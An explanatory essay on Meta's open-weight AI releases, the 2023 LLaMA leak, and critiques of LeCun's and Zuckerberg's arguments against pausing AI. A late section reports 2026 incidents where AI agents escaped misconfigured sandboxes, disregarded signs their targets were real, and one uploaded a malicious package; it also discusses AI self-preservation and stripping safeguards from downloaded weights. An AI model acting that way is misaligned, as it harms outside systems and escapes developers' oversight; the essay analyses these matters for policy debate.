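# Meta, Mark Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun on open-weight AI and calls for a pause

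## What open weights are, and how Meta's LLaMA became public in 2023

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download. The weights are the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has published the weights of many of its models since 2023. Over the same period, Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, and Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, opposed calls for a pause. A pause would halt the training or release of models above some level of capability, for a set time or until certain conditions hold. Other people have used the two men's statements to argue that a pause would be pointless because powerful models are already available to everyone.

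That argument depends partly on what a company gives up when a model's weights leave its own computers. LLaMA, a language model Meta announced in February 2023, is a good example because Meta offered it only to vetted researchers, yet it became public about a week later.

### Served models and downloaded models

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text. *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (Stanford Daily, 2023) described weights as numerical values for the strength of the connections between parts of the network. In training, a computer runs examples through the network, compares each prediction with the right answer and adjusts the weights to improve later predictions. The weights are then saved as files. Anyone who has the files and suitable hardware can run the model, and can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on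 their own examples.

Most people use AI models whose weights stay on the maker's own servers. They send in text through a website or a programming interface (an API) and receive only the answers. The maker can watch for misuse, filter requests, close accounts, swap in a repaired version or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. OpenAI can't do the same for every copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. It could stop distributing the files, which would make the model harder to get, but existing copies would keep running.

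Safeguards are also weaker on a downloaded model. A user can leave off any filter that sits outside the weights. Refusals trained into the weights take more work to remove, but Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to remove them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. It also lists benefits to the public: outside researchers can check a developer's claims, organisations can run a model on sensitive data without sending the data anywhere, and people with little money can build on work they could never have afforded.

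Meta calls its models open source, but in the strict sense the term requires more than open weights. Open source software can be used, studied, changed and shared by anyone. The Open Source Initiative, which publishes the standard definition, applies the same four freedoms to AI and says that outsiders need the training code and a full account of the training data as well as the weights. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) proposed four categories, from most to least open: open source AI with open data; open source AI in which some data may be missing; "Open Weights AI", which comes with an open source licence; and "Weights Available AI", whose licence limits how people may use the model.

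These labels make no difference to whether released weights can be recalled, since the files run the same under any licence. They matter more to who can build the next model. A person who has only the weights can run and adapt a finished model, but lacks much of what is needed to repeat the training, let alone improve on it.

### The restricted release and the leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. It came in four sizes, measured in parameters, another word for weights. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in the accompanying paper, *LLaMA*, how much text each model was trained on, in tokens (words or pieces of words), and how much computing the training took, in hours of work by one A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

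| Model | Training tokens | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B (7 billion parameters) | 1.0 trillion | 82,432 |
| LLaMA 13B | 1.0 trillion | 135,168 |
| LLaMA 33B | 1.4 trillion | 530,432 |
| LLaMA 65B | 1.4 trillion | 1,022,362 |

Touvron and colleagues trained LLaMA only on publicly available text, most of it from web pages. The version with 13 billion parameters beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on most tests. It ran on a single graphics processor, so LLaMA's smaller versions did not need a data centre. The version with 65 billion parameters was competitive with the best models from Google and DeepMind, though it trailed them by a few points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

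Meta said in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that it would decide case by case whether to give the weights to academic researchers, people in government and civil society organisations, and industrial research laboratories. The licence was intended for research and allowed only noncommercial use. Meta said that it wanted more people to study problems such as bias, toxicity and false statements, and that it was limiting access to prevent misuse. But successful applicants received the weights themselves and not a connection to Meta's servers, so the restriction depended on every one of them keeping the files private.

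LLaMA leaked on 3 March 2023, a week after Meta began taking requests for access, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. A user of the forum 4chan posted a torrent, a file-sharing link through which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so there was no central copy to delete. Meta did not deny the leak when Vice asked about it, and defended its release strategy as a balance of "responsibility and openness", according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Meta also tried to contain the spread. One user's copy disappeared from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, after Meta made a copyright complaint. Such a complaint can get a copy removed from a website that responds to it, but it doesn't affect copies on private disks.

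### Alpaca

On 13 March, ten days after the leak, a group at Stanford University presented Alpaca, a version of the 7B model that follows instructions. Meta's original LLaMA mostly just continued the text it was given. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, and prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to produce more in the same style, which gave them 52,000 examples for less than $500. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on these examples in three hours on eight A100s, for less than $100. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is known as distillation. In a blind comparison judged by the five student authors, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89 times. The students conceded that the test might be too small and too narrow.

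The $600 did not include the cost of training LLaMA, the model underneath. Alpaca's own training took eight processors three hours, or 24 processor-hours, and Meta had spent about 3,400 times as many on LLaMA. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of the researchers, told The Stanford Daily that much of Alpaca's performance came from LLaMA and that the base model was "still a key bottleneck". Alpaca is good evidence that people can cheaply alter weights they already have, but not that they can do without a large company's training run. It is also weak evidence about the leak, since academics were among the people Meta had invited to apply for access.

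Alpaca's later history illustrates the difference between running a model for users and releasing it for others to run. On 21 March the group took down its web demonstration, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters, but the code stayed public. By the end of the month a Stanford graduate, Eric J. Wang, had published a spin-off that could run on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer that sold for $55.

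### The senators' letter and Llama 2

On 6 June 2023 two US senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak. They led the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) includes the text of their letter. The senators accepted that open models help researchers find and fix faults and can keep a few corporations from dominating the field. But they complained that Meta should have expected the weights to spread and seemed to have done no meaningful risk assessment beforehand. They gave the example of a note in which a swindler poses as someone's son and asks for money, which LLaMA wrote and ChatGPT refused to write.

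Blumenthal and Hawley also wrote that the maker of a centralised model can respond to abuse, while downloadable models like LLaMA "will always be available to bad actors". They asked Meta to tell them by 15 June how many researchers it had approved, whether it had considered offering access through an API, and whether it had any policy on models too capable to publish.

On 18 July, six weeks after the letter, Meta (2023) released Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA, without the vetting. It was free for research and commercial use, with weights for both the base model and a version tuned for conversation. Wide distribution was now Meta's policy, whatever it had intended in February. The company had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA. It argued that openness was safer because many developers can test a model and solve its problems quickly. It had also paid more attention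 to misuse this time, and had testers attack the conversational models before release.

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* still required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out to ask Meta for separate permission. It barred all licensees from using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model, which rules out distilling Llama 2 into a competitor. It also banned uses including fraud, malware, weapons development and the operation of critical infrastructure. The Open Source Initiative objected, in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, that an open source licence may not discriminate against persons or fields of work. Llama 2 would count as "Weights Available AI" on the G7 scale.

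If a licensee breaks the terms of the license, Meta may end the agreement, and the licensee must then delete the model. Meta cannot turn off a copy on another person's machine, so it has to find the licensee and enforce this as a legal claim. Someone who uses the model for fraud is unlikely to delete it on request.

### The pause letter and the four premises

While LLaMA was spreading, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked that the pause be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

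LeCun opposed the proposal. The case that open weights make any such pause pointless, as others have since assembled it, has four premises:

1. Nobody can recall weights after their release.
2. New weights near the frontier, the level of the most capable models in existence, will keep appearing whatever one firm or government does.
3. Open release is safer than a concentration of AI in few hands.
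4. The danger that a pause is meant to avert is not real, or not near.

A person can hold any of these views without the others, and they count against a pause in different ways. If AI poses no serious danger, a pause is a waste even when every laboratory obeys it. If concentration is the greater threat, a pause could achieve its aim and still do harm, for instance by leaving the strongest models with the few companies that already have them. Douwe Kiela, an adjunct professor at Stanford, expressed a version of this worry in 2023, when he told The Stanford Daily that one of the safest ways forward was to keep AI out of "too few hands". Zuckerberg made concentration of power a main theme of an essay in August 2026, as Griffin and Wagner (2026) reported in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*. The lack of serious danger and the threat of concentration are both reasons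 not to want a pause, but neither settles whether one could work.

The claim that a pause could not work depends on a prediction about the supply of new weights, which is a prediction about money, chips and politics. Some evidence supports it. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models take 6 to 12 months to match what frontier closed models can do. But those estimates describe development without a pause. The Future of Life Institute said in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its demand concerned "a very small pool of actors" able to train beyond GPT-4, and suggested limiting the computation used in a training run. If the pool is small, the supply of new weights depends on a few decisions that governments might influence. The prediction looks much more plausible if the pool has grown or some of its members will not cooperate.

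Meta could not get LLaMA's weights back after they leaked, despite a restrictive licence, an application process and copyright law. The case also suggests that a rule against publishing weights is fragile once many outsiders hold copies. The institute said explicitly that its pause would not affect systems already on the market, and LLaMA was less capable than GPT-4, so every laboratory could have complied fully with the letter while copies of LLaMA stayed in circulation. Touvron and colleagues used 2,048 A100s for about three weeks to train the 65B model. The leak gave nobody processors on that scale, so it cannot by itself show that companies or governments are unable to stop future training.

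## Yann LeCun's case against pausing AI, 2023 to 2026

When the Future of Life Institute published its letter, LeCun's name appeared among the signatories. "Nope. I did not sign this letter. I disagree with its premise," he tweeted, according to IoT World Today's *Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of ‘Powerful’ AI*. He later deleted the tweet but continued to oppose the proposed pause. LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. Bengio did sign the letter, as his research institute, Mila, announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

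### The conversation with Andrew Ng

LeCun gave his reasons on 7 April 2023 in *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea*, an online conversation with Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI. He said that a call to delay research and development "smacks me of a new wave of obscurantism". He favoured regulating products that reach the public, as governments do with drugs, cars and aircraft, but thought that restricting research would only reduce the knowledge people could use to make AI safer. Ng largely agreed. When an audience member asked what would justify a pause, LeCun said that if a small trial of a product revealed real harm, the company should stop deploying it while research continued.

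This distinction between research and product development is hard to apply to the open letter. Later in the same conversation, LeCun said that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development, not research. By that classification, much of what the institute wanted to stop was product development, since it wanted laboratories not to train anything more powerful than GPT-4. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the letter, told the World Economic Forum that people had misread it as a ban on research. He wanted to hold back the development and release of stronger models until regulation caught up. He and LeCun still disagreed about timing, since LeCun wanted governments to step in when a product reaches people and the institute wanted to act before training began.

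LeCun predicted that OpenAI's lead would not last, since other groups would soon have products as good or better. Ng called a pause impractical because laboratories and countries were competing. Neither argued that open weights made a pause pointless. LeCun's prediction came closest to that argument, but it could come true even if every competitor kept its weights private.

### The printing press

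LeCun also told Ng that the Catholic Church had resisted the printing press because it would destroy society, "and it did". He said printed Bibles helped create Protestantism and brought a couple of centuries of religious war, but printing also spread science and democracy. The Ottoman Empire stopped the press, he said, and became an intellectual backwater.

The history behind this comparison is shaky. The Church was an early customer of the press, and Gutenberg's contemporaries were printing indulgences for it by the mid-1450s. Historians dispute whether the Ottoman sultans ever issued a general ban. Jewish printers were working in Istanbul by the early 1500s, although the first press for Turkish books in Arabic script opened only in the 1720s. The comparison does illustrate a real drawback of restricting a tool for knowledge, which is that nobody can list the discoveries that fail to happen.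 But a delay of more than two centuries is a poor guide to the effects of a six-month pause that would have left existing models in use. The comparison also assumes that AI, like a press, will only spread information and not act on its own, which is one of the points LeCun's opponents dispute. Someone who accepts his account of the religious wars might also see it as a reason to allow time to prepare.

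LeCun has kept using the comparison since he left Meta at the end of 2025. He now chairs AMI Labs, which he founded to build "world models" that predict how an action will change the physical world. *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he attacked US restrictions on foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos 5. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said at a trade fair in Paris. Both models are closed, so he was defending access to AI in general. The same month he rejected the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's proposal for an AI treaty.

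### The argument and its critics

On 22 June 2023 LeCun took part in a debate on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat, held in Toronto as part of the Munk Debates, a public debate series. Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and the president of the Future of Life Institute, argued that it does. LeCun argued the opposing side with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, who said that such fears were speculative and drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. A week earlier, Taylor (2023) had reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* that LeCun called the threat "preposterously ridiculous".

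About two thirds of the audience agreed with the motion before the debate, and that share had fallen by about three percentage points by the end. LeCun and Mitchell won under the organisers' rules because they had gained votes. Most of the audience still thought AI was an existential threat, so the result does little to support either side.

LeCun's argument started from the limits of current AI. He told Ng that people mistake fluency for intelligence. The latest language models had trained on about a trillion words, which would take a person 22,000 years to read at eight hours a day. Yet a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, and no robot could clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher. He said there was "no question" that machines would equal or surpass people in every domain within the next few decades. But he thought it was too early to design safeguards before anyone had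 a blueprint for such a machine, much as nobody could design seat belts before there were cars.

Hinton had once expected a similarly long wait. In May 2023, having just left Google, he told The New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. If he is right, it may be too late to start on the safeguards once the blueprint arrives.

LeCun also argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, a case he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made in Scientific American in 2019. They wrote that humans want to dominate one another because they evolved as a social species, and that a machine would have no such drive unless its designers gave it one.

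Bengio objects that a machine could resist people without any such drive. In May 2026 he warned that machines with their own "preservation goals" could threaten humanity with extinction within ten years, according to *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He had also raised AI self-preservation in a 2024 lecture in Seoul, where he said that developers must include safety from the design stage, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *'AI 4 Great Kings' Professor Bengio*. In a public exchange with LeCun in 2019, Russell gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off.

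LeCun's answer is that designers can give a machine further objectives, such as obeying people. He told Ng it was very unlikely that humans would be smart enough to build a superintelligent system but not smart enough to give it good objectives. He thinks the problem Russell describes exists in theory but is easy to solve in practice. But building a capable system and giving it good objectives are different skills, and companies have already built capable models whose behaviour they cannot fully predict.

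LeCun expects engineers to make AI safe gradually, as they did with aircraft. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that developing AI under proper safety standards would be safer than building jets (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He also said that AI improves step by step in many fields, so a superhuman AI could not suddenly appear and rule humanity.

Jets are a good example of a dangerous technology that became very safe, but aviation regulators certify a design before it carries passengers and can ground it afterwards. US regulators kept the Boeing 737 MAX out of service for 20 months after two crashes killed 346 people. LeCun could accept this as regulation of a product, but his own example would still include long compulsory halts. Tegmark's deeper objection is that trial and error only works when people survive the errors. Engineers learned from each crash because a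 crash killed at most a few hundred people. The analogy therefore can't show that AI is safe unless early AI failures are also small and easy to notice.

### Control by a few companies

Finally, LeCun argued that the concentration of power through proprietary AI was "a much bigger danger than everything else" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). But earlier, in April 2023, when someone asked whether he worried that a few companies would own the most advanced models, he answered "No", because he expected the technology to spread quickly. The two statements are compatible if he later began to fear that governments would stop it from spreading.

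In October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit, LeCun replied to Tegmark on X and accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would protect their own companies. He added that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were helping those who wanted to ban open research on AI. Hassabis disagreed and said that governments needed to start discussing the risks early. Hinton, answering a similar claim by Ng, pointed out that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. This is a good defense of Hinton himself, but it doesn't address the companies' motives. The companies' warnings could still be true even if they profited from them.

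LeCun repeated the charge on 22 November 2026, this time against Amodei alone. He accused Amodei of "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" and of wanting to stay in control, according to *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026). He also returned to the example of the Ottoman printing press. LeCun was replying to a video of Amodei. The technology blog CellCog traced the video to a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on 25 July 2023, a week after Meta released Llama 2, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 in *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026).

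Amodei had told the senators that a company can monitor a model it controls, cut off a user or change what the model will do. He said that after an uncontrolled release, the model is "entirely out of your hands". The leak of LLaMA had already shown this. In his post, LeCun attacked Amodei's motives but did not dispute the point.

He did have some evidence that people at OpenAI had exaggerated before. In February 2019, when Amodei was its vice president of research, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse. 观察者网 cites a later test in which Cornell researchers had people rate the credibility of the model's text out of ten. The full version scored 6.91, and a version about half the size scored 6.72. Withholding the largest GPT-2 therefore seems to have prevented very little. But the test used a 2019 model that wrote short passages of text, so it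 is weak evidence about models that can break into computer networks.

Four months before LeCun's post, on 27 July 2026, Amodei wrote in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, limits on chip sales to China, and action against industrial-scale distillation. He also doubted that openness always favours defenders. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years to deploy.

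LeCun's charge misdescribes this policy, but it is somewhat plausible as a prediction of the policy's effects, since a strict test could keep the strongest open models off the market and Anthropic sells closed ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Anthropic was also the most prominent company missing from a letter that urged Washington not to restrict open weights. OpenAI and Google did sign the letter, so two of the three companies LeCun had accused were publicly defending open models by 2026, whatever their leaders wanted in 2023.

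### The break-ins of 2026

LeCun's confidence was tested more severely in the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into real computer systems. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running programs. In July, agents built by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents were "totally preventable". He said the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do" but that their sandboxes, the closed-off environments meant to keep them from affecting anything outside, were "leaky and horribly designed".

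Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The account partly supports LeCun. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. A properly sealed sandbox would have prevented all four break-ins. Anthropic also found no attempt by the models to hide what they were doing, so these cases are not examples of AI plotting against people.

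But Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning that the models acted against their developers' intentions. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. A human security tester who noticed signs that the target was a real company would be expected to stop and ask. Both the sandbox and the models' judgement failed, and LeCun's explanation covers only the sandbox.

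His view that the break-ins were preventable is also less comforting than he suggests, because Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their own models during tests. If four of the best-funded AI companies could not keep their models inside their sandboxes, it is hard to be confident that everyone else will. A regulator who looked only at products on sale could easily have missed these failures, because they happened in testing.

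LeCun's own position also contains a tension. In Seoul, he argued that a system must be able to predict the consequences of its actions, and asked how anyone could otherwise make sure it would behave safely (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). He thinks language models largely lack this ability, which is why he is building world models. It would follow that agents based on language models are hard to make safe. That is a reason for some concern about the agents companies already use, but LeCun told Forlini that he had no such concern.

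### Theorems and housework

In January 2026, LeCun still insisted that language models will never reach humanlike intelligence (Fortune, 2026). In April he told an audience that "AI sucks" because systems that manipulate language fool people into thinking they are smart (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). By October he was making an exception for mathematics and software development, saying in Seoul that present AI otherwise mostly replays knowledge that people have already accumulated. In *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*, Jo (2026) reported the same contrast between AI that can prove theorems and robots that struggle with chores a ten-year-old can do untrained.

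The exception soon became much larger. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that he had found it with Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

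In 2023 LeCun told Ng that language models "can't really plan at all" and could only produce plans they had stored. Claude could not have stored a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had one. Alpöge guided the work, but the claim that such models only repeat what they have read is no longer tenable in mathematics. LeCun can reply that mathematics suits these models because it is orderly and predictable, unlike kitchens and roads. He may well be right about robots, and Alpöge's proof is not evidence against that view.

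LeCun's exception includes software, which weakens his argument. Many of the dangers that worry supporters of a pause, including cyberattacks, could come from systems that are excellent at coding but cannot do housework. The distance to humanlike intelligence was a fairly good reason for calm in 2023, when a model that could not do housework could not do much else unaided either. By late 2026, that distance is a poor guide to how much damage a model could do.

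None of this proves that AI will cause human extinction. The break-ins were limited, and people still disagree about whether a much more capable system would resist human control. But the premise that the danger is unreal or far off is now considerably weaker. In 2023, LeCun advised taking corrective measures once real harm appeared on a small scale, and the break-ins look a lot like that kind of harm.

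### The part that open weights play

Most of LeCun's case against a pause does not depend on open weights. If language models are a dead end, or machines have no wish to dominate, a pause is unnecessary for open and closed models alike. His defence of research and his comparison with the printing press do not depend on open weights either. Only his argument about concentrated power does, but a pause that also stopped the leading closed laboratories would at least keep them from pulling further ahead.

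Several of LeCun's reassurances work better for closed models than for open ones. Ng told the audience in 2023 that it was a strong defence that governments could make companies shut down their servers if AI caused harm. Shutting down servers does not stop a copy that someone has downloaded, and neither does LeCun's own remedy of withdrawing a harmful product. In Seoul, 박 reported, LeCun said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, but people who have the weights can undo that. If safety depends on well-built sandboxes, the safety of an open model depends on the sandbox of every person who runs it.

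LeCun can still hold that these risks are worth taking to prevent a few companies from controlling AI. That is a judgement about which danger is greater, and it needs an argument that wide access makes people safer.

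## Zuckerberg's case that open release is safer, in his essays of 2024 and 2026

Zuckerberg has argued in two essays that open release is safer. He published "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward" on 23 July 2024, together with Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that he called the first open source model at the frontier. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which he signed on 10 August 2026, extends the argument to superintelligence, or AI that exceeds human ability. The first essay is mostly about why Meta publishes weights, while the second is about who should have power over AI, and open weights are only part of his answer.

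### Linux and Meta's interests

In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that he expected AI to develop the way operating systems had. The big computer companies each developed their own closed version of Unix, but Linux, a free alternative whose code anyone can read and change, overtook them all. Developers first liked Linux because it was cheap and easy to modify, and he wrote that it later became more advanced and more secure as well. It now runs most cloud servers and, inside Android, most phones.

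The comparison with Linux works better for cost and popularity than for safety. A programmer who finds a flaw in Linux can point to the faulty line and send in a correction, but nobody can read or correct a model's weights line by line. Even when code is readable, outsiders can be slow to notice a problem. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the open source security library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for two years. Open weights help with safety research that needs direct access to the parameters, but Tse and colleagues point out that a repaired version helps only the users who switch to it.

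Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta had its own reasons for releasing its models openly. Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for Apple devices, and he did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. If other companies built tools and chips around Llama, Meta would benefit from their work. Meta also didn't make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away cost it little revenue.

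Critics have since questioned how closely Meta's interest matches the public's. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, quote Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future. Lane agrees that open AI is important, partly as a protection against hacking, but objects that only Meta will benefit if everyone uses systems Meta designed, even fully open ones. He wants as much competition as possible. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500 word AI letter never mentions advertising once* counts 23 uses of "balance of power" in the 2026 essay.

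This means that Meta's support for openness could change with its business, though it does not make Zuckerberg wrong about safety. One of his reasons from 2024, that Meta's business did not depend on selling access to AI models, is already weaker, because in 2026 he planned to auction extra computing power to paying users.

### Accidents and bad actors

The 2024 essay divides the harms of AI into unintentional and intentional ones. Unintentional harms include bad medical advice and scenarios in which an AI copies itself or pursues a goal that harms humanity. Zuckerberg thought open models should be much safer in this respect because more people can examine them. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 belong in this category, since their developers didn't intend them. But they happened during the companies' own tests, so publishing the finished models afterwards would not have prevented them.

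Zuckerberg distinguished intentional harm by individuals and small groups from intentional harm by states. He argued that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep small bad actors in check. His example was Meta's social networks, where the company's AI catches less sophisticated attackers.

Meta has advantages on its own networks that few defenders have elsewhere. It can see every account and delete any of them, and a scam post that slips through usually does limited damage. A hospital, by contrast, can't inspect the computers of everyone who might attack it. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which limits small actors and concentrates the misuse risk among well-resourced attackers. This gives Zuckerberg's case some support, but those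 attackers are also the hardest for a large institution to check.

### What a release adds

People who download a model can remove its safeguards. Zuckerberg replied in 2024 that models learn from information already on the internet, so the first thing to ask is whether a model enables more harm than a Google search does.

This is a version of marginal risk, which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define as the risk that open models add beyond closed models or existing technologies such as web search. To measure it, a researcher has to:

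1. identify the threat and who would carry it out;
2. establish how much of that risk exists without open models;
3. establish what defences exist;
4. show what open models add;
5. consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition;
6. state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They judged that open models added little risk when used to automate the search for software flaws, but considerable risk when used to make fake sexual images of real people. One of the 25 authors worked at Meta, though the second finding does not favor open release.

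In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) directly compared language models with the internet. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model the production of a virus. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other also had the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Models seem to have helped with some of the work. Of the people who had them, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, and they got further through almost every stage. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

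This only weakly supports Zuckerberg's comparison with search, because so few people finished that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The models were closed, but they ran without the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, so the trial is a reasonable guide to what an open model of the same ability would have offered a novice. We can't infer from it how much the stronger open models of late 2026 would help.

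Hacking requires no laboratory skill, and open models have improved at it quickly. On 23 October 2026 the Chinese laboratory Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This changed what the model learned, not only what it would refuse to do. Moonshot also tested how often its models could exploit real software flaws. The released model succeeded on 81% of the tasks, only about a tenth fewer than the 90.5% for a version whose training data had kept the cyberattack material. The released model still solved far more than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3%.

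The risk that K3.1 Pro added depends on which model it is compared with. It added none compared with DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test, but it scored nearly 48 percentage points higher than K3, which Moonshot had released in July. If every developer compares its model only with the latest rival, each release can look harmless while attackers' tools keep getting better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment that Bengio chaired, warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial increase in overall risk. Casper and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that it was still unclear how much risk open models would add compared with closed ones.

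### Would spies steal the weights anyway?

Zuckerberg's remaining safety argument in 2024 concerned states such as China. He wrote that America's adversaries are good at espionage, that a model fits on a thumb drive and is relatively easy to steal, and that most technology companies are far from able to prevent the theft. He argued that closing the models would therefore leave the best AI with a few big companies and hostile states, while startups and universities missed out.

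Zuckerberg was right that a model can fit on a thumb drive. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, which fits on a one-terabyte drive. He may well have been right about security too. But a risk of theft is a poor reason to publish. A state that steals a model has good reasons to keep it to itself, whereas publication gives the model to that state and to any criminal who wants it. Theft can also fail, or succeed only after the model is out of date, while publication guarantees that the state gets the model and can't be undone.

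The argument is stronger when it is about who loses access. If hostile states will get the model anyway, keeping the weights secret mainly hurts honest users. But many of those users could work with the model through an API. A smaller group needs the weights themselves, such as safety researchers and organisations with data they can't send elsewhere.

### The lawyer and the hacker

In 2026 Zuckerberg argued that safety in general depends on a balance of power. People and institutions with competing interests check one another, he wrote, so the safest course is to give everyone superintelligence. He gave the example of a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong, but he argued that if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today.

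This is a good argument against a monopoly, but it relies on features of a courtroom, where the two sides take turns, a judge decides between them, and the loser can often appeal. It also assumes that the lawyers are equally good. Zuckerberg's own plan would give everyone a free version and let them bid for more computing power, so a rich litigant could still have a better AI lawyer.

His second example is closer to the real dispute. If only one person had a superintelligent hacker, he wrote, they could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to find and repair the weaknesses in their own systems. But as Kapoor and colleagues point out, an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them.

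Finding a flaw is also only the start of fixing it. In March 2017 the developers of Apache Struts, an open source program for building websites, published a repair for a serious flaw. The credit bureau Equifax still hadn't installed it in May, when hackers used the flaw to get in. They took data on about 147 million people. AI can write repairs faster than people can, but organisations still have to test and install them, often on old equipment they can't easily switch off.

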